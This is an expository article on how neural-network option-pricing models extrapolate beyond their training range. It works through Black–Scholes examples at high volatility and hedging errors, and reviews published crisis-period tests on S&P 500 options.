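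### Scaling, random seeds and the slope at the edge

In *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, a Risk.net article, Michael Konikov of Numerix warns that pricing networks can give "completely unpredictable and uncontrolled results" outside the training region. The experiments above suggest that the general shape of the price function there is fairly predictable once the activation function is known, but that its slope is much less predictable.

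A network's prices can be nearly right close to the edge of its training range while their slope is badly wrong. Suppose its price is one cent too low at a volatility of 29% and one cent too high at 30%. The slope is then wrong by two cents per percentage point. If the network continues in a straight line, this slope error alone makes the price at 80% wrong by about $1. The fit also tends to be weaker near the edge. Liu and colleagues found that their surrogate's average error fell slightly when they tested it only on the inner part of the training range.

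The random seed sets the starting weights, which affect the slope through the positions of the kinks. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, analysed networks in which only the output layer learns. The first layer keeps its random weights, so the kinks stay where the seed put them. The fitted curve can bend only at the kinks, some of which may lie outside the data. In one of their examples, every training output is 1, yet the fitted network curves into a U shape outside the data. Training can move the kinks in an ordinary network, but the kinks of units that are switched off for all the training examples stay where they started.

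Input scaling changes where the kinks lie in relation to the data. For a unit that computes max(0, b + vx), the kink is at x = −b/v. If the inputs are raw volatilities of 0.1 to 0.3, many kinks can lie above 0.3 and bend the curve there. Rescaling the volatilities to run from −1 to 1 usually puts more of the kinks within the range of the data. On that scale, a volatility of 0.8 becomes 6, far outside that range.

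### A worked example: from 30% to 80% volatility

This example is an idealised calculation, not a test of a trained network. A share costs $100, the interest rate is zero, and the options mature in three months. The Black–Scholes formula gives the reference prices. A hypothetical network has learned from volatilities of 10% to 30% and matches these prices exactly throughout that range. A crisis then raises volatility to 80%.

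If the network continues along its tangent, its price is

F(σ) = R(0.3) + (σ − 0.3)·vega(0.3)

where R is the formula's price. At a volatility of 30%, the at-the-money call costs 5.979 and has a vega of 19.891 per unit of volatility. The network's price at 80% is therefore 5.979 + 0.5 × 19.891 = 15.92. The correct price is 15.85.

The put with a strike of 80 costs 0.404 at a volatility of 30% and has a vega of 5.884. The network extends this price linearly to a volatility of 80%, which gives 0.404 + 0.5 × 5.884 = 3.35. The correct price is 6.39, so the network is about 48% too low.

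| Option | Price at 30% | Tangent network at 80% | Correct price at 80% | Tangent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, strike 100 | 5.98 | 15.92 | 15.85 | +0.5% |
| Put, strike 90 | 2.02 | 9.39 | 10.57 | −11% |
| Put, strike 80 | 0.40 | 3.35 | 6.39 | −48% |
| Put, strike 70 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 3.37 | −84% |

A network whose output stays flat beyond the edge of its training data would keep the prices in the second column. It would price the at-the-money call at 5.98 (62% too low) and the put with a strike of 80 at 0.40 (94% too low). Prices from a real tanh or sigmoid network might rise further before levelling off, as they did in the network Rocha and colleagues trained.

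The errors of the tangent network differ so much because of curvature, meaning how quickly vega itself changes as volatility rises. The error is exactly

R(σ) − F(σ) = ∫ (σ − s)·R″(s) ds, from s = 0.3 to s = σ

where R″ is the second derivative of the price with respect to volatility. In the Black–Scholes formula it equals vega·d₁d₂/σ. For the at-the-money call at 30%, d₁ is 0.075 and d₂ is −0.075, so their product is almost zero and the curvature is only −0.4. For the put with a strike of 80, d₁ is 1.56 and d₂ is 1.41, and the curvature is 43.

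The put's price curves because its chance of paying out rises sharply with volatility. At 30% volatility, the formula gives the share about an 8% chance of ending below 80. At 80% volatility, the chance is 36%. Each extra point of volatility at first adds more to the put's value than the last one did, which a straight line drawn at 30% doesn't capture. The at-the-money option has close to an even chance of paying out at either volatility, so its price rises almost in a straight line.

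The largest percentage errors are on the low-strike puts that serve as crash protection. A bank that checks only the at-the-money price would miss them. Even at a volatility of 150%, about where the VXO peaked in 1987, the tangent network prices the at-the-money call at 29.85, compared with a correct price of 29.23.

The tangent prices also allow static arbitrage. At 80% volatility, the network prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at $19.39, $15.92 and $11.02. These prices violate the butterfly condition by $1.43 at the 100 strike, even though the network's price for that call is within half a percent of the correct one.

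Curvature causes similar errors when a model extrapolates to strikes outside its data. *Neural Networks Learning the Radon–Nikodym Derivative* (2026) simulates a market in which the share price can jump. Implied volatilities fall across the strikes used for fitting, then rise at higher strikes. A straight-line extrapolation keeps falling, so its estimate for a one-month call with a strike about 18% above the share price is more than 60% too low.

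The size of the error also depends on what the network outputs. In the worked example, a network that outputs implied volatility would only have to learn that its output equals its input, and a straight line would correctly extend this relationship to 80%. Van den Berg's network outputs a probability distribution for the share's return, and a formula calculates prices from it. Since the probabilities cannot be negative, the prices cannot break the butterfly condition. But the distribution can be wrong outside the sampled region, and van den Berg does not certify the prices there.

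### Vega, delta and hedges

A trading desk uses a pricing model's slopes as well as its prices. Noguer i Alonso (2026) argues in *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* that a surrogate trained only to match prices is therefore not enough, and proves that errors in its slopes limit how well a hedge can work.

In the worked example, the tangent network's vega stays constant above 30% volatility, at its value for 30%. Its delta still changes with volatility, because the tangent has a different slope at each share price. The figures below assume that the network is exact at every share price up to 30% volatility. A trained network would only approximate this. Vega is given per percentage point of volatility.

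| At 80% volatility | Correct | Tangent network | Flat network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega of call, strike 100 | 0.196 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Vega of put, strike 80 | 0.150 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Delta of call, strike 100 | 0.579 | 0.580 | 0.530 |
| Delta of put, strike 80 | −0.224 | −0.336 | −0.059 |

The tangent network's at-the-money slopes are almost exact, but for the put its vega is 61% too low and its delta is 50% too large in magnitude. A desk using this network for the put would underestimate its exposure to volatility and overestimate its exposure to the share price.

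Suppose the desk has sold 1,000 of these puts, each on one share, and buys at-the-money calls to offset the volatility risk. It needs 766 calls but buys only 296 because it relies on the tangent network's vegas. If volatility then rises from 80% to 90%, the desk loses $1,519 on the puts. The full 766 calls would earn back $1,494, but the 296 calls earn only $577, so the desk loses about $940 on a position that its model shows as hedged. A network that stays flat would show no volatility risk, so the desk would have no reason to buy calls.

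To offset the share-price risk of the puts alone, the desk should sell 224 shares. The tangent network leads it to sell 336. If the share rises to $105, an ordinary daily move at 80% volatility, the desk gains $1,032 on the puts and loses $1,681 on the shares, a net loss of $649. With the correct hedge, the net loss would have been $89. With the flat network, the desk sells 59 shares and loses about $920 if the share falls to $95.

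Hedging also depends on gamma, the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves. Noguer i Alonso shows that gamma largely determines the hedging error when a desk can adjust its position only at intervals. A ReLU network's price function is made of straight pieces, so its gamma is zero between the kinks and undefined at them, even inside the training range. *Deep learning calibration of option pricing models* (2019) therefore recommends smooth activation functions, including a version of softplus (a rounded form of ReLU), to make delta and gamma continuous. But softplus also approaches a straight line for large inputs, so a softplus network can still miss the curvature of put prices at high volatility.

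## Measuring the error with a known correct price

The 80%-volatility calculation used an idealised network. The builder of a trained surrogate can measure the network's own error, F(x) − R(x), by running the reference pricer on inputs outside the training range.

### The controlled test

The builder trains the network on a known range, such as volatilities from 10% to 30%, and then freezes its weights. New test options from inside that range give the baseline error. Further test sets raise the volatility in steps, to 30–35%, then 35–40%, and so on up to 80% or more, while the other inputs stay within their training ranges. The reference pricer calculates the correct price of every test option. The builder repeats the training and tests with several random seeds, because the starting weights affect the slope of the network's output outside the training range.

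Testing in small steps of volatility is useful because the error can grow faster than the distance from the training range. In the earlier example, the tangent network would price the low-strike put 7% too low at a volatility of 35% and 16% too low at 40%. At 80%, its price was 48% too low. A builder who stopped at 35% would see an error of five cents and might conclude that the network extrapolates well.

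The builder must also know what the training data contained. *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* (2026) compares a surrogate network's prices with Monte Carlo prices for its full sample, the Covid period and a period of La Niña, a climate pattern that disrupts harvests. The two sets of prices were close in all three, on examples held out of training. This is evidence of extrapolation only if the training data contained no other prices from the stressed periods. Otherwise it shows that the network can interpolate between crisis examples.

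A network's prices still need to be compared with a known correct price when its training loss is low. Some networks learn by reducing violations of a pricing equation instead of copying example prices. *Adaptively trained Physics-informed Radial Basis Function Neural Networks* (2026) warns that even a well-trained network of this kind can have a low loss and still be far from the correct solution.

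### Choosing the error measures

No single number describes the result, so a test report needs several:

- Signed error: F(x) − R(x), which is negative when the network's price is too low.
- Relative error: the signed error divided by the correct price, R(x).
- Root-mean-square error (RMSE): the square root of the average squared error.
- Worst-case error: the largest absolute error in the test set.

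The sign of the error matters because a dealer loses money by selling options too cheaply and loses customers by asking too much. But signed errors can cancel when averaged. If a network prices one option $2 too high and another $2 too low, its average signed error is zero.

An average of absolute errors avoids that problem but can still obscure large errors in one region. Suppose a test set has 1,000 options, and the network is wrong by one cent on 990 of them and by $3 on the other ten. The mean absolute error is four cents, and the RMSE, which gives large errors more weight, is 30 cents. Both are far below the typical error for a bank whose portfolio consists mainly of contracts like those ten. Both figures depend on the mix of options in the test set, which may differ greatly from the mix in the bank's portfolio.

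The remedy is to group the test options by strike and maturity and report the errors for each group. *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2025) does something similar for American puts, which the holder can exercise early, and Asian options, which pay according to an average price. It plots the signed error against moneyness and maturity, using volatility surfaces absent from the network's training data. A test of crisis performance would repeat this plot at each step away from the training range.

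A ten-cent error is 1% of the price of a $10 option but 50% of the price of a 20-cent option. Relative error is therefore more informative than dollar error for cheap crash protection, but it becomes unstable as the correct price approaches zero. The worst-case error is only the largest error the builder found, so it tends to rise with the number of options tested. The builder should report how many options they tested and search more densely where errors are already large.

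Delta and gamma need to be measured separately from price. *Beyond Time Induction* (2026) compares several neural solvers for the Heston model under ordinary, near-maturity and stressed conditions. The solvers matched the prices closely, but errors in delta and gamma were more visible, especially where the price curves sharply or the share is far below the strike. Part of the cause is that the solvers work with x, the logarithm of moneyness, and converting their derivatives into delta and gamma multiplies errors by e^(−x) and e^(−2x) respectively. When the share price is half the strike, these factors are 2 and 4.

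### Noise in the correct price

A reference price from a simulation is an estimate, unlike the exact price from a formula. If the network's RMSE is e and the simulation adds independent noise with standard deviation s, the measured RMSE is √(e² + s²). With a true error of 5 cents and noise of 10 cents, the measured RMSE is 11.2 cents, mostly because of the simulation noise. The builder can estimate s by running the simulation twice with different seeds and dividing the standard deviation of the price differences by √2. Noise usually increases with volatility because payoffs vary more from path to path, so the outer steps of the test need more paths.

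Simulated reference prices are least reliable for options that rarely pay. If an option has a one in 10,000 chance of paying and the simulation uses 10,000 paths, there is a 37% chance that no path pays. The reference price is then zero and the relative error is undefined. Brigo and colleagues add a small constant to their simulated prices to avoid numerical problems in such cases. Their surrogate also outputs an uncertainty estimate, but this combines the network's error with the simulation noise.

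Two reference methods for the same model can also disagree. Sester and Xu valued a two-year catastrophe bond with eight coupons at 0.378 of its face value by simulation and 0.315 with an equation solver. Their network, trained on the simulation, gave 0.382. Its error against the simulation was therefore about 0.004, much smaller than the gap of about 0.06 between the two reference methods. A builder has to resolve such a gap before treating either price as correct.

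### Training at a single volatility

For their workshop paper *On the Limitations of Neural Networks for Option Pricing*, Raheja and Pochhi (2025) trained models at a volatility of 20% and tested them at 30%. In their abstract, they report "significant errors" at the higher volatility and attribute them to fundamental limits on what current network designs can represent, rather than to problems in optimisation.

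Missing data could explain the same result. If every training example has a volatility of 20%, the examples don't show how the price changes with volatility. If volatility is an input to the network, each unit in the first layer multiplies it by a weight. Because the input never changes, the product is a constant that the unit's bias term could supply instead. Training can therefore fit the prices at 20% perfectly and leave the effect of volatility close to arbitrary. A polynomial or a lookup table fitted to the same examples would have the same problem.

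If volatility is not an input, the network must return the same price at 30% volatility as at 20%. The basic design in *Finance-Informed Neural Network* (Aboussalah, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes only the time and the asset's price as inputs. It is trained to hedge the option along simulated or historical price paths, so the volatility of those paths is built into its prices. *Adaptively trained Physics-informed Radial Basis Function Neural Networks* treats a change in volatility as a new training task and compares retraining from scratch with fine-tuning a network trained at the old volatility.

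A network that ignored a rise in volatility would make large pricing errors. With a share price of 100, an interest rate of zero and one year to maturity, an at-the-money call costs 7.97 at a volatility of 20% and 11.92 at 30%. If volatility rose from 20% to 30% and the network kept the old price, that price would be 33% too low. A put with a strike of 80 rises from 1.19 to 3.53, so the same network would price it 66% too low.

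The Black–Scholes surrogate of Liu and colleagues, an ordinary ReLU network, was accurate across volatilities from 1% to 100%. This is also direct evidence that ordinary networks can represent prices at both volatilities, so at least for simple European calls, the errors don't come from an inability to represent the prices.

The choice of inputs could still reduce the error in some cases. Suppose a network is trained on options with a volatility of 20%, maturities of up to one year and an interest rate of zero, so its examples cover every total volatility (σ√T) up to 0.2. An option with a volatility of 30% and a maturity of 0.44 years also has a total volatility of about 0.2, so the training data already contain its price. A network that takes σ√T as an input can use that price, but one that takes σ and T separately has no training examples that link the two.

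To test whether missing data caused the errors, the builder could train the same design on volatilities from 10% to 40% and test it again at 30%. If the errors disappeared, missing data would explain them. If they remained, the cause would be the design or the training procedure.

### A test with low errors outside the range

Karatas, Oskoui and Hirsa (2019) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Supervised Deep Neural Networks (DNNs) for Pricing/Calibration of Vanilla/Exotic Options*, writing that their networks could price options "reasonably outside the initial range of the training set with very low error".

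The training data covered moneyness from 0.8 to 1.2, maturities from one day to three years and volatilities from 5% to 50%. The tests used moneyness from 0.6 to 0.8 and, separately, maturities from three to five years. The table shows RMSE as a percentage of the strike, converted from mean squared errors, for networks trained on 240,000 prices from the Black–Scholes model or a close approximation. An up-and-out put becomes worthless if the share price rises to a set barrier.

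| Option | Inside the range | Moneyness 0.6–0.8 | Maturity 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European call | 0.42% | 0.37% | 1.14% |
| Up-and-out put | 0.40% | 2.37% | 0.69% |
| American option | 0.50% | 0.96% | 2.85% |

For European calls at low moneyness, the network's RMSE is lower than inside the training range, but these calls are also much cheaper. With every input in the middle of its test range, the call is worth about 2.1% of the strike, so a typical error of 0.37% of the strike is about 18% of the call's price. The share of price variation that the network failed to explain rose about sixfold, from 0.21% inside the training range to 1.30%.

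The up-and-out put did worse on both measures. Its RMSE rose sixfold at low moneyness. For a more complicated model with jumps, trained on 160,000 prices, it rose from 0.56% to 3.57% of the strike. Karatas and colleagues label this test "deep out-of-the-money", which is correct for calls. But a put is in the money when the share price is below the strike, so these puts are valuable and the errors are large in dollars.

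A model that becomes more accurate inside its training range can still get worse outside it. When Karatas and colleagues increased the training set for American options from 160,000 to 240,000 prices, the RMSE inside the range fell from 1.06% to 0.50% of the strike, but the RMSE for maturities of three to five years, which were outside the range, rose from 1.91% to 2.85%.

One apparently strong result is doubtful because the reported figures do not fit the stated training range. The paper describes a network trained only on European calls with moneyness of 0.6 to 0.8, which then priced calls between 0.8 and 1.2 with an RMSE of 0.37% of the strike. For the training range, it reports a mean squared error of 0.000018 and an R² (the explained share of variation) of 99.91%. Since R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct prices, these figures imply a variance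 of about 0.020. But no call in the stated range is worth more than about 0.23 of the strike, which limits the variance to (0.23/2)², or about 0.013. The data behind these figures probably covered a wider range than the paper states, so the test may have been partly interpolation.

None of these tests raised volatility above 50%. The longer maturities increased total volatility only slightly. If the test options were drawn evenly, about 86% of them had a total volatility below the training maximum of 0.5 × √3, or 0.87. The paper's conclusion is reasonable for European calls slightly outside the training range when error is measured in dollars, but the tests provide little evidence about errors at 80% volatility.

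### Errors at the edge

Liu and colleagues tested the same surrogate on its full training range and on a narrower part of it:

| Input | Wide test set | Narrow test set |
|---|---|---|
| Asset price divided by strike | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Time to maturity | 0.2 to 1.1 years | 0.3 to 0.95 years |
| Riskless interest rate | 2% to 10% | 3% to 8% |
| Volatility | 1% to 100% | 2% to 90% |

The largest error was about 0.06% of the strike on the wide set and less than 0.04% on the narrow one. The RMSE barely changed, from about 0.0090% to 0.0084%, so it barely reflected the larger errors near the edge. The comparison shows that the worst errors can begin before the training range ends. Both sets are inside that range, so it does not measure errors outside it.

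The edge also takes up more of the range than it appears from the table. Each input's range is only modestly smaller in the narrow set, but the reductions multiply across four inputs, so the narrow set covers a third of the wide set's volume.

Sester and Xu examined errors in the top and bottom 5% of each continuous input's range. For bonds with gamma-distributed insured losses, the mean absolute error rose most near the limits for maturity, by about a fifth, from 0.0027 of face value over the whole test set to 0.0033. With lognormal losses, which produce more extreme events, the increase was also about a fifth, from 0.0031 to 0.0037.

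With lognormal losses, the largest error among their 120,000 test bonds was 0.033 of face value, about 11 times the mean. The same maximum appears in the results for bonds near the edge of the range for interest rate, for catastrophe frequency and for the loss threshold that triggers the bond, and in the results for bonds with the fewest or the most coupons. A single bond at the edge in all four respects probably produced it. Only about 30 of the 120,000 bonds would fall into such corners by chance, so they barely affect the average error for any one edge.

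Sester and Xu tested whether their network's prices still moved in the right direction beyond the training range. The training data covered interest rates from 0% to 8% and 30 to 40 catastrophes a year, and the test grids extended to 12% and to 25–45 catastrophes. They found no violations in 100,000 comparisons for each input. But a ReLU network can pass this test easily, because if its price falls as the interest rate rises at the edge of the training range, a straight-line continuation will keep falling.

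### A hedge tested with jumps in volatility

In *Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets*, Baradel (2025) tested how a hedge performs when volatility behaves differently than in the training data. No trading strategy can remove all the risk in his simulated market, so there is no unique correct price to compare with, and he measured the profit or loss left after hedging.

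The contract was a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the share ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. Baradel added the network's output to a Black–Scholes baseline and used its slopes to determine how much of the share and of an ordinary call to hold as a hedge. Volatility normally drifted back towards 20%, but it could jump upwards by a fixed amount. Baradel trained three networks, one each for an average of 0, 0.5 and 2 jumps a year, and tested each at all three frequencies.

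| Training jumps per year | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | wider spread, slightly more large losses | hedge collapses, catastrophic losses on some paths |
| 0.5 | slightly worse than at 0.5 | excellent | slightly worse than at 0.5 |
| 2 | stable | stable | wider spread than the 0.5 network in its own market |

Baradel presents these results as plots and descriptions, but his earlier test of the same design without jumps gives figures. Even in that test, in the market the network was trained for, a digital option was difficult to hedge. The profit or loss had a standard deviation of 28.6% of the option's Black–Scholes price, and the worst 1% of paths lost at least 85% of that price.

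Training with 0.5 jumps a year added little error in calm conditions and greatly reduced the error at 2 jumps a year. The contract's two-year life helps to explain this. At 0.5 jumps a year, 37% of training paths have no jump, while about 2% have at least four, the average number at 2 jumps a year. The network therefore trained on many calm paths and some very turbulent ones, whereas the network trained without jumps had no turbulent examples of this kind. At 2 jumps a year, only about 2% of paths have no jump, which may be why Baradel found the network trained at that rate more conservative.

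Jumps also raise average volatility. With Baradel's speed of mean reversion, the long-run average is 20% plus one-fifth of the jump size times the number of jumps a year. If each jump added 20 percentage points, the average would be 22% at 0.5 jumps a year and 28% at 2.

The experiment changes both the network's inputs and the relationship between those inputs and the best hedge. After a jump, the ordinary call becomes more expensive, so the network receives inputs unlike those in its training data. The possibility of further jumps also changes the best hedge for inputs that were in the training data. The results cannot show how much of the loss came from each change.

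### Distance, dimension and payoff

These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the tests went very different distances beyond the training range. Karatas and colleagues exceeded the limits by up to half the width of the range for moneyness and up to two-thirds for maturity. For a network trained on volatilities from 10% to 30%, a market at 80% is two and a half widths beyond the limit. Raheja and Pochhi trained their models on data with a single volatility, so the range had no width and even a test at 30% was outside it.

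A crisis changes volatility, skew, interest rates and moneyness at once, but Karatas and colleagues extended one range at a time, and Sester and Xu varied one input at a time on their grids. Errors from separate tests cannot simply be added. In the earlier example, high volatility alone caused an error of 0.5% for the at-the-money call, but high volatility combined with a low strike caused one of 48%. Testing every combination is impractical, since six values for each of eight inputs would require 1.7 million reference prices. A builder can instead move the inputs together along the paths they took in past crises, and also test the corners where errors inside the training range were largest.

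The error at a given distance outside the training range then depends on the shape of the price function. A ReLU network can stay close to the function if it is nearly straight beyond the edge of the range, but even a correct slope at the edge doesn't help if the function turns, as implied volatility does in the simulated market of *Neural Networks Learning the Radon–Nikodym Derivative*.

A contract can be easy to extrapolate in one input and hard in another. For the up-and-out put of Karatas and colleagues, the error rose sixfold at low moneyness but less than doubled at long maturities, a smaller increase than for the European call. Most of the reassuring results concern European calls, which already have fast pricing methods in many models. Banks most need a surrogate for contracts such as autocallables, which have barriers and payoffs that change abruptly, so a bank has to run the test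 on each type of contract it intends to price.

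## Testing on option data from real crises

A test on market data compares the network with prices that dealers quoted, instead of with its reference pricer as in the controlled test. It therefore measures F(x) − M(x), the whole error a trading desk would have faced. It is the only test available for a market-trained network. The result depends heavily on which days the network has already been trained on.

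### How to design the test

To find out how a network would have priced options in the first days of a crisis, a researcher has to recreate what its builder knew beforehand:

1. Choose a cut-off date before the crisis, and use only earlier prices for training and validation.
2. Freeze the network, including its weights and the averages that scale its inputs.
3. Give the frozen network each crisis day's inputs, such as the index level and the latest volatility, and compare its prices with the market's.
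4. Price the same options with a simple benchmark.

The scaling in the second step is easy to overlook. Suppose the training volatilities have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A volatility of 80% then enters the network as 12, the number of standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher recalculates the scaling on crisis data with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the same volatility enters as 1. The network then prices the option as if volatility were only 25%, because that is what an input of 1 meant during training.

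A random split lets crisis prices into the training data. Suppose a researcher trains a network on a random 90% of all quotes, and a put from 16 March 2020 is in the test set. The training set then has a 99% chance of containing that day's quote for the next strike up, the next strike down or both, so the network only has to interpolate between prices from the same day. Retraining during the crisis also changes the test, but less drastically.

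| Training data | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all days, including the crisis | Interpolation between known crisis prices |
| Earlier days of the same crisis | How well a retrained network adapts |
| All earlier years, including an older crisis | Whether one crisis prepares the network for the next |
| Calm years only | Extrapolation to a first crisis |

A bank that retrains its network every night would want to know how well the network adapts to a crisis. Retraining cannot help on the first day, however, because it requires crisis prices as training data. The volatility spike of August 2024 was largely over by the first afternoon, before a nightly retraining could have used its prices.

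The benchmark should be a method that a trading desk could have used at the time. The simplest is the Black–Scholes formula with each option's implied volatility from the previous close. If implied volatility jumps from 60% to 80% overnight, this benchmark prices a one-month at-the-money call on a $100 share at $6.90 when the market price is $9.19, an error of 25%. A day later, it uses the 80% volatility. A network that cannot beat this benchmark does not make prices for ordinary listed options more accurate. For oil in April 2020, the benchmark would have to be the Bachelier formula.

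Market prices are also less exact than prices computed from a formula. Researchers usually take the midpoint between the bid (the highest price a buyer offers) and the ask (the lowest price a seller accepts), and the gap between them widens in a crisis. If the bid is $9 and the ask is $11, a network price of $10.80 is 8% above the midpoint but still a price at which someone might trade. A test should therefore also report how often the network's price falls between the bid and the ask.

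Even a well-designed test can include few crises. A data set may contain millions of option quotes, but the VIX has closed above 80 in only two episodes, in 2008 and 2020. The quotes within each episode move together, so they are closer to two observations than to millions. Researchers who work after a crisis also know what happened. If they try several designs and publish the one that did best in March 2020, the crisis has influenced their choice of model, even if the training data end before it.

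### S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2022

The most detailed date-split test here is in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025). Brini, Hsieh and colleagues used daily prices of S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2022, about 4.57 million for out-of-the-money puts and 2.84 million for in-the-money puts, and trained separate networks for the two groups. They left out options with less than a month or more than 18 months to run, so the tests don't cover the shortest-dated contracts.

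The networks had only two hidden layers of four ReLU units each. Their inputs were the index level, strike, maturity, interest rate, dividend yield and a volatility estimate from a GARCH model, which calculates current volatility from the size of recent returns. Brini and colleagues updated this estimate every day, so even a frozen network received up-to-date volatility information during a crisis. A second version of each network also took the Black–Scholes price as an input.

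The researchers trained each network both on an expanding window of all data since January 1996 and on a rolling window of only the latest three years. In both cases they tested it on the following six months, then moved forward half a year and retrained, which gave 48 tests between 1999 and 2022.

The table shows the mean absolute percentage error for out-of-the-money puts in three of those test periods. This is the average size of the pricing error as a percentage of the market price.

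| Test period | Training period | Network | Network with Black–Scholes input | Black–Scholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2008 | Jan 1996–June 2008 | 42.7% | 30.7% | 51.4% |
| July–Dec 2008 | July 2005–June 2008 | 196.9% | 111.1% | 51.4% |
| Jan–June 2009 | Jan 1996–Dec 2008 | 63.1% | 36.4% | 47.3% |
| Jan–June 2009 | Jan 2006–Dec 2008 | 215.7% | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Jan–June 2020 | Jan 1996–Dec 2019 | 30.5% | 39.0% | 74.6% |
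| Jan–June 2020 | Jan 2017–Dec 2019 | 35.1% | 30.3% | 74.6% |

The two training periods that end in June 2008 exclude the worst of the financial crisis. Only the longer one includes the turbulent markets of 1998 and 2002, when volatility reached roughly half its later peak. At first sight, the network trained on the longer period extrapolated acceptably and the other failed badly.

The network trained on July 2005 to June 2008 had an average error of 215.5% on its own training data, higher than its error in the crisis. It was already inaccurate before the crisis began, so its crisis error may have another cause and is weak evidence about extrapolation.

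This problem was common with rolling windows. In 11 of the 48 tests, the network without the Black–Scholes input had a training error above 100%, and in all 11 it then did worse than Black–Scholes in the test period. Several of those test periods were calm, such as the second half of 2004. There were only two such cases with expanding windows. Brini and colleagues attribute the instability to the abrupt removal of older data, but a shorter history alone does not explain why a network fits the remaining data so badly.

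Training may also have failed. With only four ReLU units in a layer, an unlucky initialization can leave all of them outputting zero for every example, so the network returns the same price for every option. Training from several random seeds would help show whether the cause was the initialization or a lack of data. In either case, a bank that checked the training error would have rejected these networks before using them.

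The last row of the table is the cleanest test of extrapolation, because that network was trained only on data from 2017 to 2019, which contain nothing like March 2020. It fit its training data with an error of 33.7%. In the first half of 2020 its error was only slightly higher, at 35.1%, and less than half that of Black–Scholes. The network trained on all data since 1996 did a little better, but its training data included prices from 2008.

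### What the percentages conceal

An average over half a year can hide a large error during the crash. The first half of 2020 had 125 trading days, and the crash, from 20 February to 23 March, took up 23 of them. If the network's error had been 80% on crash days and 25% on all others, with the same number of options each day, its average would have been 35.1%, the figure in the table. Daily or weekly results would show how large the error was during the crash.

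Percentage errors also tend to fall when options become more expensive. This may be why the network with the three-year history had a higher error in the calm second half of 2019 (46.2%) than in the first half of 2020.

The measure also caps the error at 100% when a price is too low, unless the price is negative, but has no cap when a price is too high. In late 2008, Black–Scholes had an average error of 98.1% on puts it valued at less than 7.5 cents, meaning it treated them as practically worthless. The network trained since 1996 had an average error of 233.7% on the same puts, so it priced many of them at more than twice their market value.

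The training method contributes to this. Brini and colleagues trained the networks to reduce the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to one dollar and grows linearly beyond that. Pricing a 10-cent put at 60 cents adds 0.125 to the loss, although the error is 500%, while pricing a $100 put at $90 adds 9.5 for an error of 10%. Training therefore gave most weight to expensive options, whereas the test weighted cheap and expensive options equally.

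Errors broken down by moneyness are more informative for a bank that sells crash protection. The next table shows them for late 2008, using the network trained on data from 1996 to June 2008, and for early 2020, using the network trained on data from 2017 to 2019. Neither network had the Black–Scholes price as an input.

| Index level above the strike | Late 2008: network | Late 2008: Black–Scholes | Early 2020: network | Early 2020: Black–Scholes |
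|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 16.8% | 31.7% | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| 10–20% | 49.5% | 58.7% | 27.5% | 77.0% |
| 20–30% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 40.8% | 90.3% |
| 30–50% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 103.7% |

In late 2008 the network's advantage disappeared once the index was more than 20% above the strike. In early 2020 the advantage persisted at every level, but an average error of 67% is far too large for quoting prices to clients. These results agree with the idealised calculation for 80% volatility, in which the tangent network was nearly right at the money but 84% too low for the lowest-strike put. But the market data do not show how much of the error came from extrapolation, because errors for these puts were often as large in calm periods.

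Percentage errors are smaller for in-the-money puts, which cost much more. The two corresponding networks had errors of 7.0% in late 2008 and 6.1% in early 2020, compared with 17.3% and 28.8% for Black–Scholes.

### Do networks do better in volatile markets?

Brini and colleagues conclude that their network beats the other models especially "during periods of elevated volatility". The results for late 2008 and early 2020 support this if the network had learned its training data properly. Linear regression, which they also tested with squared and combined inputs, did much worse. When it was trained on all data since 1996 without the Black–Scholes price, its error was 137.3% in late 2008 and 134.9% in early 2020.

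Other turbulent periods do not fit the conclusion. Between July 2000 and June 2003, while share prices fell after the technology boom, the expanding-window network without the Black–Scholes input had a higher error than Black–Scholes in all six half-years, though only slightly in the first. In the first half of 2001, its error was 266.4%, compared with 34.0% for Black–Scholes. Its error was also higher in the first halves of 2008 and 2009. The early networks had only a few years of data and far fewer listed options to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

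Brini and colleagues compared the network with a Black–Scholes benchmark that used a single GARCH volatility for all strikes at a given maturity, so the benchmark could not reproduce the higher implied volatilities at low strikes. A trading desk would not price listed puts this way. The network's advantage is evidence that it learned the usual shape of the volatility surface, but it may still be less accurate than pricing with the previous day's implied volatilities.

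GARCH volatility can also be too high after a crash. In early 2020, Black–Scholes had an error of 103.7% on the puts with the lowest strikes, which is possible only if the formula priced some of them at more than twice their market value. Past returns had become more volatile than option traders expected returns to be over the following months.

Brini and colleagues also checked their networks for static arbitrage. They took 123,587 options, changed one input at a time in small steps and recorded the network's price at each step. As they should, put prices rose with the strike for 93.5% of the options and were convex in the strike for 95.1%. They should also rise with maturity, but did so for only 82.9%, although the abstract describes the prices as arbitrage-free. Most violations were small and occurred several steps away from the option's actual strike or maturity. A bank that shifts inputs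 by large amounts in a stress test would therefore be more likely to encounter these violations than one that prices only today's contracts.

### Three phases of 2020

Gradojevic and Kukolj tested models on 71,445 S&P 500 calls from the first half of 2020. They divided the data into the weeks before the crash (1 January to 19 February), the crash (20 February to 23 March) and the recovery (24 March to 15 June), and tested on the last 10% of the data in each phase. The models for the crash had therefore already been trained on crash prices, so the results show how well models adapt to a crash, not how a network trained in January would have priced options in March.

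They compared an ordinary neural network, a support vector machine (another method for fitting curved relationships) and two models built from decision trees (a random forest and extreme gradient boosting). The inputs were moneyness, maturity, implied volatility, trading volume and open interest (the number of contracts outstanding). The implied volatility, an average estimate from the data vendor, gave the models a direct measure of how expensive options had become, whereas the networks of Brini and colleagues relied on past returns.

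- **Before the crash:** all the learned models were much more accurate than Black–Scholes. The random forest's root-mean-square error was almost 70% lower.
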